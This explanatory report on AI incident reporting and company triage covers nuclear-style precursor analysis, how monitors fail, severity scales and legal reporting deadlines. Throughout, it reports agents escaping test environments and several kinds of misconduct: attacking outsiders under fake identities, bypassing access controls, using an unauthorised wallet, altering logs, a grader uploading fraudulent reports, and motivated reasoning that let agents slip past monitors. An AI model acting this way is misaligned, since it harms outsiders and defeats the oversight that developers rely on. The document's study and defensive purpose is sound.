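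The most useful question is probably whether the event was stopped by design or by luck. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time. Its general security systems detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If the agent had not used Tor, the alert might have come much later. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and a human reviewer refused to approve it. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

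It can be hard to tell whether a safeguard or luck stopped an incident. Code review is a designed safeguard for an open-source project, but AISI had no part in it, so from the institute's side it was luck. A model may also stop itself only by chance. An internal research model at Anthropic broke into outside accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. When researchers restarted it from points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time. Even when a safeguard works as designed, the incident can be alarming. If a filter blocks a model's correct and detailed instructions for making a pathogen, the company has learned that the model can produce them.

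### How nuclear regulators put a number on a close call

In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a programme called accident sequence precursor analysis. Its analysts review events at American nuclear plants and estimate the conditional core damage probability of each, which is the chance that the fuel would have become hot enough to start breaking down or melting, given what went wrong.

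The analysts begin with a model of the plant that sets out the chains of failures that could end in core damage, with a probability for each failure. They set the probability to 1 for equipment that failed during the event. Equipment that worked, or wasn't needed, keeps its ordinary probability of failing, so that good luck doesn't lower the estimate. They then add up the probabilities of the chains that end in core damage.

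An event that scores at least 10^-6 (one in a million) generally counts as a precursor. The threshold is higher for some events that shut the reactor down, so that routine shutdowns do not qualify. An event that scores at least 10^-3 (one in a thousand) is a significant precursor.

Here is a simplified calculation with invented numbers. A storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two emergency diesel generators, and the chance that both fail is 0.002. If they do, a steam-driven pump can cool the reactor until its batteries run down. The chance that the pump fails is 0.05, and the chance that nobody restores power before the batteries run down is 0.1. Core damage can then come about in two ways:

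- both generators fail and so does the pump: 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001;
- both generators fail, the pump works, but power does not return in time: 0.002 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.00019.

The total is 2.9 × 10^-4, which makes the storm a precursor but not a significant one. Suppose instead that one generator was out for repair when the storm hit, and that the other had a 0.04 chance of failing. Replacing 0.002 with 0.04 raises the total to 5.8 × 10^-3, well into the significant range. Even if a generator started at once in both cases and the harm was the same, the second event would be twenty times as serious.

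A fault that weakens a safeguard without starting an accident needs a different calculation, in which the analyst multiplies the increase in the yearly chance of core damage by the fraction of the year the fault lasted. If a broken pump raises the yearly chance from 10^-5 to 10^-4 and nobody notices for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the fault has added 9 × 10^-5 × 0.2, or 1.8 × 10^-5, to the chance of core damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve, found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. The lining had held and nobody was hurt. The commission estimated that the corrosion had added about 6 × 10^-3 to the chance of core damage.

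### The same calculation for an AI event

Suppose that an agent leaves its test environment and reaches the open internet. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What else would have to go wrong for a catastrophe | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Live monitoring does not stop the agent | 0.2 |
| The agent goes on to a system that could cause mass harm, such as a chemical plant's controls | 0.01 |
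| That system's own defences fail | 0.05 |
| Nobody notices and cuts the agent off in time | 0.1 |

The product of these numbers is 10^-5, so the incident counts as a precursor by the nuclear standard. If the developer had not switched the monitoring on, the first number would be 1 and the product would rise to 5 × 10^-5. OpenAI's weakened monitoring would need the calculation for a degraded safeguard instead, which depends mainly on how long the monitoring stayed weak and how many agents were running at the time.

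The arithmetic is easy, but the answer is not yet reliable. Nuclear engineers work from plant drawings and decades of records on pumps and valves. They map the possible causes of each failure in a diagram called a fault tree, and they broadly agree on how to draw one. AI has no agreed fault tree, or even an agreed list of the ways an escaped agent could cause a catastrophe. The second number in the table is therefore a guess, and two competent engineers could easily disagree on whether it should be 0.0001 or 0.1. Using 0.0001 lowers the result to 10^-7, so the event no longer counts as a precursor, while using 0.1 raises it to 10^-4.

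Safeguards can also fail together, so multiplication works only if each number is the chance of failure given that the earlier safeguards have already failed. This is why nuclear analysts give the two generators above a joint chance of 0.002 instead of 0.0016 (0.04 × 0.04). In AI the shared cause may be the model itself. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the PyPI incident, because the same bad reasoning that led to the attack also led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. (Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests.) If the staff in the fourth row rely on the same reasoning as the monitor in the first, their chance of missing the problem once the monitor has missed it might be 0.8 instead of 0.1, which would make the whole event eight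 times as serious.

Unlike a pump, a model also adapts. During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 needed an email account. It tried many providers, looked for a phone number to register with, briefly looked for money to buy one, and finally found a free provider that PyPI had not blocked. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Each new model may also behave differently from the last, so failure records go out of date far faster than they do for valves.

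The nuclear thresholds don't suit AI either. One in a million is a sensible cut-off for fewer than a hundred American reactors, which together produce a handful of precursors a year. If AI companies had 100,000 events a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, they could expect one catastrophe a decade, even though no single event would look important.

A law should therefore not make reporting depend on a calculated probability. It would be more useful to borrow two habits from analysts. They give no credit for a safeguard that happened to hold, and they write down what was left between the event and a catastrophe, noting where a single cause could have defeated several safeguards at once. A company can do both in an afternoon without inventing any numbers.

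### Replaying the AISI incident

Investigators of an AI incident, unlike those of an air accident, can rerun it with one thing changed. They can restart the model from a saved point, alter the information it has and see whether it acts differently. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona", which the model had used for real people. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns. Another AI system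 wrote the responses that websites and tools would have given, so nothing reached the real internet. They ran 25 continuations for each number of additions.

The extra information did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers paused the run and asked, about four additions were enough for the model to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Only an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made much difference, and the model still continued the attack in three of 25 samples.

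Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's conclusions depended on which answer would let it finish the task. They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly use them too. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its world was fake. Every clearly invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas confusion alone would presumably produce errors in both directions.

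The experiment began in the middle of an attack, so it measured only whether the model would stop. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident gave somewhat different results. As at AISI, general hints that the internet was real did not change what Mythos 5 did. But one blunt line in the latest output, identifying the machine as a live host on the public internet, ended its attempts to upload the package by the original route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, and it may explain why facts placed in a summary did so little at AISI.

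Momentum and motivated reasoning can occur together, and Anthropic found signs of both. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the PyPI incident one at a time, without the surrounding context, and the copies read 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real after about 1% of its actions.

### Results for newer models

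The AISI team built 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The team also examined the models' stated reasons for not doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
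| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

The last column is as important as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but mostly because it judged that the attack wouldn't work, which gives little reassurance that a more capable successor wouldn't try. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could hold in memory before the exercise ended.

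Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute the improvement to training. Those models suspected they were being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and they may behave differently when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

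Absolute rates vary widely between tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. That is at least thirty times the rate AISI recorded for those two newer models. The tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so the figures don't contradict each other. Mythos 5 was the worst of the Claude models in both tests, and that ranking is safer to rely on than any single percentage.

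Anthropic published its own assessment of the AISI incident on the same day in October as the AISI team. It called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum, the company rated the case about as serious as the PyPI incident but somewhat less of a departure from the task, because the model had tried permitted methods first. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped improve the newer models, while AISI could not rule out that those models had merely noticed they were being tested. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the first explanation, but it had already withdrawn a more favourable account of its models once the evidence went against that account, and it has agreed to let the outside evaluator METR examine its own four incidents.

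### Engineering failure or misalignment

The summer's incidents look familiar to a security engineer. Somebody connected a hacking exercise to the internet, by mistake in Anthropic's cases and on purpose in AISI's, and nobody was watching closely enough. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, which are ordinary remedies meant to work however a model is inclined to behave. With these in place, the institute resumed most of its testing about two months after the incident. The incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe as its four.

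On the other view, the models were misaligned, meaning that they did not reliably act as intended or respect the limits they had been given. The best evidence is that, in the same simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs while several other models almost never did. A flaw in the set-up cannot explain that difference. Faulty instructions cannot explain everything either, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also presents case studies outside hacking exercises, in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

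The rarity of the incidents is weak evidence that models would refrain from attacking outsiders they could reach. Most tests prevent such access, so millions of runs in sealed environments could be uneventful even if the models would attack given the chance.

Both explanations are largely right. Bad engineering explains how the models were able to reach real people, and misalignment explains why they attacked them. Either a sealed network or a better-behaved model would have prevented the attack on the maintainer. The engineering matters more for stopping the next incident of this kind, since companies can fix it in weeks, but the misalignment matters more for judging how dangerous future models might be. Customers want agents because they can use the internet, send messages and run software, and no company can seal off an agent that has to work in the outside world.

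There is good evidence that Mythos 5 was misaligned, but much less evidence about why. Anthropic looked for a root cause in the model's training and did not find one. The AISI researchers could not inspect the training, and they describe their own explanation as a hypothesis.

To help settle how much each explanation contributes, researchers could give equally capable models tasks with clear limits and a legitimate solution that works. If the attacks nearly disappeared, the engineers' explanation would be the stronger one. Researchers could also study records of ordinary use, where agents have real access to the outside world and less reason to suspect a test. Retraining would provide more direct evidence. If a developer changed only the part of training suspected of rewarding bad reasoning, and attacks then became rarer among models that did not suspect a test, that would suggest the model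 was the cause. Anthropic has a first result of this kind, in which more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on one separate test.

Companies can be required to report an incident before its cause is known. In the first days, an authority needs to know what the model did, whom it affected, what stopped it and what else would have stopped it. A company can usually establish these facts from its logs. It can mark the cause as unknown and report it later. If the duty to report depends on the cause, a company has an incentive to choose an explanation that lets it avoid reporting. A company may also sincerely believe the milder explanation, as Anthropic did in July.

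The cause does matter eventually, because it determines who else is at risk. A badly configured network endangers the people one test can reach, whereas a flaw in a model reaches every customer and outside tester who uses the model. AISI was an outside tester of Mythos 5 and neither built nor sold it.

California's definition makes the cause matter in a less useful way. Its deception clause requires deciding whether a false statement counts as deception, which is close to the question that AISI and Anthropic spent months on. Even a firm answer would probably not have changed whether the AISI incident met the definition, since Mythos 5 injured nobody and tried to deceive a stranger rather than its developer.

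## Triage and escalation inside the company

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but each team dealt with its own problem, and apparently nobody had the job of asking whether the problems were connected.

A reporting duty depends on somebody having that job. **Triage** is the sorting of suspected incidents by severity and urgency while the facts are still incomplete. **Escalation** means passing a suspected incident to someone with the authority to contain it or report it. The work has a natural order:

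1. take in the report (intake);
2. save the evidence;
3. contain the agent;
4. set a provisional severity;
5. work out which legal definitions the event meets;
6. decide whether to report it;
7. revise the earlier decisions as facts arrive.

The first three steps may take minutes, while the last can go on for months.

### How the company finds out

At intake, a duty officer on call at all hours decides only whether to open a case. The officer may have nothing but an alert, an email or a colleague's remark, so opening a case shouldn't require proof.

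Most alerts come from automated monitors. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The federal guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone.

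Staff sometimes notice problems the monitors miss, but they may not report them. An engineer who sees an agent do something odd may assume another team already knows, or may not want to halt a colleague's experiment. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was rolling out a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. Staff reports should go straight to the duty officer, not through the manager whose project might have to stop.

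Users report problems too, usually to customer support, where a report that the model gave dangerous chemistry advice can sit in the same queue as refund requests. Support staff need a short list of the kinds of reports to forward immediately.

People outside the company whom an agent has harmed may be the first to know about an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to create inbound channels for them, but these are of little use if nobody checks them at the weekend.

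The remaining source is the company's own old logs, which it can search again when it learns of a new kind of failure.

### Tracing an action to an agent

After Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI's staff took four days to connect it with their own tests. A victim who can't tell whose agent did the damage doesn't know which developer to call, and a developer that receives a complaint can't stop the right agent until it finds the run responsible. GovAI therefore recommends that lawmakers require more reliable attribution, the ability to trace an action to a particular agent, the model behind it and the company running it.

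Much of this is careful record-keeping. A developer can give every run its own login credentials, send all outgoing traffic through one gateway, and log which run made each connection. When a victim supplies a time and an internet address, an engineer can then look up the run. If hundreds of agents share one account, all their activity appears in the logs under a single user. Saul (2026), who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to prepare for incidents by cataloguing their "non-human identities", the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses to identify itself.

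Agents could also carry a digital signature that outsiders can check. With one, the State Department might have learned in May that Anthropic's model was filling in its visa forms, five months before the company did. A signature would not help identify an agent that uses a stolen login or hides its traffic through Tor, and those are the cases where attribution matters most. In those cases the gateway's records may be the only reliable trace, and there will be no records if the agent bypassed the gateway.

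Developers have little commercial reason to make harm easy to trace to their agents, so a legal requirement makes sense. It should specify a result, such as identifying the responsible run within an hour of a complaint, and let engineers choose the method.

### What OpenAI found by looking back

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. They dated from January to 6 October, and most were from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not discover or disclose most of the 19 cases until months later.

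Late discovery and late disclosure are different failures, and for most of the 19 cases it is unclear which one occurred. The four newest are clearer. All happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. It marked two of the four "critical", so at least one critical case went unnoticed until August or later.

In one of the two critical cases, an agent bypassed access controls after a government website blocked its request, and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In the other, an agent that was supposed to look up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. In a third case, on 26 June, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the wallet to make a payment. OpenAI discovered the incident in September.

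Some of the evidence was clear to anyone who looked. In the hospital data case, the agent repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it wasn't sure its actions were "ethical". An automated grader was already checking the agent's answers, but it marked some correct and others incorrect, and it did not consistently flag the conduct. A grader checks whether an agent completed its task, so a company that relies on grading as its monitoring will miss agents that succeed by forbidden means.

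OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its misalignment monitoring to all evaluation and reinforcement learning traffic. It may now be noticing problems faster, since the case of 6 October, in which an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, was public within ten days.

When Anthropic searched its old records, it also found break-ins it had missed at the time. Johnson writes that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. A new search is worthwhile whenever a company improves its monitor or another developer discloses a new kind of failure. The head of incident response should be able to order one without asking the teams whose work it will examine. Companies will rightly object that searching raises their incident counts and so penalises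 those that look hardest, so a regulator who compares companies should take account of how much each has searched.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a company runs a million agents a day and that one run a day is a true incident. Its monitor catches 99% of true incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. Those would be excellent figures for a monitor, but it still produces:

- true flags: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 a day;
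- false flags: 999,999 × 0.001, or about 1,000 a day.

Only about one flag in a thousand is real. The monitor rarely flags a harmless run, but it checks about a million of them a day, so false flags far outnumber real ones. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 21 full-time reviewers. Each would see a real incident about once every 21 working days, and it is hard to stay alert for that long. Without a monitor, the company would need more than 10,000 people to read every run at five minutes each.

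The usual remedy is a second review, often by a slower and more capable AI system. Suppose this review forwards 95% of the true incidents it receives and 2% of the false flags.

| | Monitor alone | Monitor and second review |
|---|---|---|
| False flags reaching people | About 1,000 a day | About 20 a day |
| Chance that a flag is real | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 22 |
| Share of true incidents reaching people | 99% | 94% |
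| True incidents missed in a year | About 4 | About 22 |
| Human reading time | 167 hours a day | 3.5 hours a day |

The second review makes the work possible for a small team, but the company now misses about six times as many incidents. A manager who looks only at the daily queue would see the improvement but not the additional missed incidents.

The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer makes different mistakes from the monitor. If both are similar models reading the same transcript, they may both flag the same harmless oddities. If half the false flags got through instead of 2%, people would have 500 a day to read. Both models may also accept the same bad excuse from an agent. It is better to give the second reviewer different evidence, such as network records instead of the agent's own account.

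People can check a random sample of the flags that the second reviewer dismissed. Checking fifty a day would catch only about one of the 18 true incidents the reviewer wrongly dismisses each year, but over time it would give some idea of how much the reviewer misses. Planting known incidents among ordinary runs would test the reviewer more quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA list validating and securing monitors as one of their ten key practices, separate from monitoring.

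Grouping related flags may help more than a better monitor. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within a week, or roughly 100 a day. If the team was already getting 1,000 flags a day, these agents would have raised the count to 1,100, an increase a tired team could easily attribute to chance. If the software had sorted flags by destination, the team would have seen 100 agents heading for one company's servers.

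### Saving the evidence and stopping the agent

The duty officer should be able to preserve evidence without anyone's approval, because doing so is urgent and takes little effort. The officer needs to save the agent's instructions, written reasoning and commands, the exact model version, the network records, and the state of the machines the agent used. A saved point from which engineers can restart the run is especially valuable, since AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident depended on one.

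Evidence often disappears because someone fixes the problem. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt the package service in July, they wiped the message board that would have shown them what the agents were doing. Routine deletion of old logs also destroys evidence, though more slowly. Agents can also change records, as some did during that breach, so the logs should go to storage that agents cannot write to.

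GovAI wants lawmakers to specify what data developers must preserve. A company that chooses for itself can keep little and later say truthfully that it has no evidence of an incident. The main objection is privacy, because logs of customer use contain personal information that the company would otherwise delete. Training and testing logs raise this problem much less. A year seems a reasonable minimum for keeping them, since OpenAI took up to three months to find some of its June cases.

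The agencies recommend mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". They also recommend a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios in advance, with automatic enforcement where possible. Saul suggests drawing up a containment decision tree beforehand that covers what the company can isolate without breaking its live products and the consequences of doing nothing.

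The duty officer should be able to stop any test. Shutting down a product that hospitals and banks rely on can itself do harm, so an executive should make that decision. Johnson reports that the agencies want company leaders, once informed of the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That is good advice for restarts, but it could be dangerous for pauses if staff wait for a busy executive while an agent is loose. A simple rule would be to let many people stop a test and limit restarts to a few.

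Freezing a machine is usually better than deleting it, because freezing stops the agent and keeps the evidence. But if the agent is hurting someone and only a crude shutdown will work, stopping the harm matters more than keeping the evidence.

Containment most often fails because it is too narrow. Engineers stop the agent they noticed and leave others running with the same passwords. After OpenAI wiped the message board, the agents had a new one within days. The agencies therefore advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before they resume.

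### A four-level severity scale

NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to establish "clear indicators, criteria, and severity scoring" for control incidents and near misses, but do not supply a scale. One possible scale follows. In it, "principal safeguard" means any of the four protections listed with the sample trigger, such as the barrier between a model and outside systems.

| Level | Criteria (any one is enough) | Who decides | Response |
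|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Fault | Unintended behaviour within the agent's limits that affected nobody outside | Engineer in charge of the run | Fix it and keep a record |
| 2: Near miss | A principal safeguard stopped a model or an intruder; an agent broke a minor limit, such as a spending cap | Duty officer | Review the same day |
| 3: Breach | A model or a person got past a principal safeguard; a model attacked or deceived outsiders without authorisation; a model hid its actions from the developer | Head of incident response | Stop related runs and call a lawyer within an hour |
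| 4: Emergency | Serious harm has happened or could follow within days; the developer cannot stop the model; an outsider has copied unreleased weights | Chief executive or a named deputy | Warn the people at risk and the authorities at once |

The person running the experiment can raise the level but shouldn't be able to lower it once it is above Level 1, because that person has the most to lose from a pause. Every decision-maker needs a deputy with the same powers, since incidents happen at night and during holidays.

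To choose between Levels 3 and 4, the head of incident response should ask what else would have to fail for the event to become a disaster, and whether the event was stopped by design or by luck. The most common mistake is to grade an event by the harm done so far.

People outside the company also need to know what its labels mean. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 6 October that OpenAI's chief executive expected to disclose further incidents, but none as severe as those already public. Ten days later, the company had added two cases it called critical. Both statements may be accurate, since the Hugging Face breach was very serious, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing the criteria for "critical".

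### Moving uncertain cases up

The facts needed to choose a level are often missing, and the case should then default to the higher level. If the duty officer cannot rule out a Level 3 criterion within half an hour, the case is at Level 3 until someone rules it out.

This follows from comparing the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose that a needless escalation costs $5,000 in staff time and paused work, and that escalating a real incident too late costs $1 million on average. Escalation then pays whenever the chance that the incident is real exceeds about 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in 200. A flag that has passed the second review has a one-in-22 chance of being real, well above that threshold, while a raw flag from the monitor, at one in 1,000, is below it. The dollar figures are invented, but waiting for proof would make sense only if escalating too late cost far less than this.

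Another reason to escalate is that a false escalation takes an hour to reverse, whereas an agent may copy itself or spread a password while staff discuss how to classify the incident. Senior staff may also know something the duty officer doesn't, for example, that another team had the same problem last week.

Twenty needless escalations a day at $5,000 each would cost about $36 million a year. If a person can clear 18 of the 20 with a ten-minute look, the cost falls to under $4 million, so only cases that remain uncertain after that look should be escalated. The effect on staff may be worse than the expense. Executives whom the duty officer wakes every week for nothing will start to ignore the calls, and engineers will stop mentioning anything odd if their work is halted every time they do.

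So the default needs limits. Someone should review each uncertain case within a few hours and lower its level if the facts allow, and the company should not punish anyone for a false alarm raised in good faith. The company should also track how many Level 3 cases it later downgrades. If it downgrades nearly all of them, the criteria are probably too loose, and if it never downgrades any, staff are probably waiting for too much proof.

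### Legal classification and the decision to report

The case file should record an incident's severity separately from whether the law requires a report, because one doesn't determine the other. The theft of a company's best model is a Level 4 emergency, but California requires no report until someone is hurt. A loss of control that breaks one person's wrist may be reportable even if the engineers have already fixed the cause and consider the incident minor.

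A lawyer should classify the incident with an engineer who has read the logs. They need to establish what the model did, who or what it affected, whether anyone was injured, whether it misled the developer, how much computing power went into training it, and which places the event reached. The lawyer should ask the engineer for facts, not legal conclusions. Instead of "Was this deception?", which calls for an opinion, the lawyer can ask "What did the agent write, and what information did it have at the time?", which the engineer can answer from the logs.

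A less obvious mistake is to change "no known injury" to "no injury" as the file passes between staff. They should keep each unknown marked as unknown, next to the name of the person trying to find out.

At Level 3 the head of incident response decides whether to report, and at Level 4 the chief executive does. Both will be under pressure to wait, perhaps because the cause is unclear or because a product launch is a week away. One safeguard is to let any one of the decision-maker, the lawyer and the head of safety require a report, but to require all three signatures and a written reason for a decision not to report. The legal deadline limits how long they can argue.

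When a company warns its competitors about a flaw, the warning doesn't replace any report it may owe the state. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes continuous sharing of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from formal notice to a designated authority.

The company should keep the case open after filing the report and set dates for someone who did not make the original decision to review it, say after three days, two weeks and two months. Anthropic took about six weeks to withdraw its first, milder account of its break-ins, and a company that never reopened its cases would still be relying on its first account.

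### One invented event, hour by hour

A developer is training agents to write scheduling software for water pumps. The agents practise on a simulated utility and are not allowed to use the internet, but a faulty gateway setting lets them reach it.

| Time | What happens | Level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 02:10 | An agent logs in to a real water utility in California with a password it found online and changes the pump schedule. | None | Nobody at the company knows |
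| 02:14 | The monitor flags the connection. An AI reviewer assumes that the utility is the simulated one and dismisses the flag. | None | AI reviewer |
| 06:40 | The utility's operator sees the water pressure falling, restores it by hand and traces the login to the developer. | None | Utility's operator |
| 07:25 | The operator writes to the developer's incident address. The duty officer finds the dismissed flag but can't yet tell what the agent changed. | 3, by default | Duty officer |
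| 07:35 | The officer freezes the agent's machine, copies the logs and pauses 400 runs that use the same gateway. | 3 | Duty officer |
| 08:20 | The logs show that three more agents logged in to the utility. Nobody knows what they did or whether a hospital has lost water. | 4, by default | Head of incident response |
| 08:45 | The chief executive is on a flight. The named deputy telephones the utility, warns the state and federal authorities, and pauses all tests of the model. | 4 | Deputy |
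| 10:30 | The utility confirms that the other three agents changed nothing and that no hospital lost water. | 3 | Deputy |
| 11:30 | The lawyer knows of no injury, so no report to California appears to be compulsory. The company sends one anyway. | 3 | Head of incident response |
| Day 14 | At the two-week review, the utility mentions that its operator broke a finger turning a valve on the first morning. | 3 | Lawyer and head of incident response |

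The company lost five hours because the AI reviewer assumed, as the agent may have, that the utility was part of the exercise. Checking the address against a list of simulated machines would have shown in seconds whether it was.

The emergency at 08:20 turned out to be a false alarm, and the company lost a morning of testing. The company was still right to treat it as an emergency, because at that moment it could not rule out that a hospital was without water. Only people at the utility could do that.

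The broken finger doesn't change the incident's severity, but it may mean the company is now legally required to report it, because California's loss-of-control clause covers any bodily injury. A lawyer could argue that the valve caused the injury, not the agent, but the operator was at the valve only because of the agent. The company should assume the duty applies and send the state an updated report. It would have learned of the injury on the first day if someone had asked whether anybody was hurt, "including while fixing it".

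### What companies and agencies have published

California requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The statute does not set a minimum level of detail, and a company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. For example, a company can more easily keep a promise of "prompt" review than a promise to review every alert within an hour.

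The safety policies that the four largest US developers had in 2025, before the duty took effect, started from different places.

- **Anthropic's** Responsible Scaling Policy came closest to an incident procedure. It committed the company to prepare for security incidents involving model weights, for severe jailbreaks and for a pause in training, and to run exercises. In December 2025 the company published a separate compliance framework for California's law.
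- **OpenAI's** Preparedness Framework was clearest about who decides. An internal advisory group reviewed the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and a committee of the board oversaw them.
- **Google DeepMind's** Frontier Safety Framework required a response plan when a model approached a dangerous capability. The company also aimed to inform government if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.
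- **Meta's** Frontier AI Framework tied its measures to a model's risk level. At the highest level, Meta would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts.

All four documents mainly covered what a model could do and whether to release it. A duty officer with an email from a water utility would have found little in them about whom to call or what to save.

OpenAI's later document, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026), is closer to what such an officer needs. It covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, which examples it will report and what each report will include. But it is voluntary, and because it concerns misalignment, it does not cover the theft of weights or criminal misuse of a model.

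Government guidance has gaps as well. NIST held a workshop on incident management in May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published the findings as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a short bulletin about the report, lists the work still to do:

- updating NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents;
- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare;
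- monitoring and collecting evidence;
- sharing information about incidents;
- clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users.

The general guide describes four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review afterwards. In an abstract for the workshop, published by NIST (2026), Saul argues that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. To recover from an ordinary break-in, for example, engineers can remove the intruder's software and restore a clean copy of the system, but if the fault lies in a model's weights, every copy has it.

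Officials' own ideas changed quickly between May and October. At the May workshop, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and cases of misuse or malfunction. Its working definition of misuse or malfunction required that the system "caused harm". By October, after the summer's break-ins, NIST and its partners had defined a control incident without requiring harm to outsiders. A company that built its severity scale on the May definition would have left out many events that the October guidance covers.

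The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. A drill can be simple. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails in a high-stakes setting. To be useful for triage, a drill should include problems that occur in practice, such as an error in the first message, a chief executive who can't be reached, and a relevant log that is due for deletion that night.

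Deciding who is responsible for what is probably the hardest item on NIST's list. When Mythos 5 attacked an outside programmer's project during AISI's test, AISI controlled the runs and could stop them, but only Anthropic could examine how it had trained the model, so neither could follow the whole procedure alone. Before a test begins, the developer and the outside tester should agree in writing who can stop a run, who keeps the logs, who warns any victims and who tells the authorities.

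## Deadlines and when the clock starts

A reporting deadline sets a number of hours or days and the moment they start to run. The starting moment can matter more than the number, although commentary on these laws mostly compares the numbers.

| Law | Time limit | Clock starts on | Urgent cases | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Optional |
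| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has | Same as California | Optional |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | Same as California | Optional |
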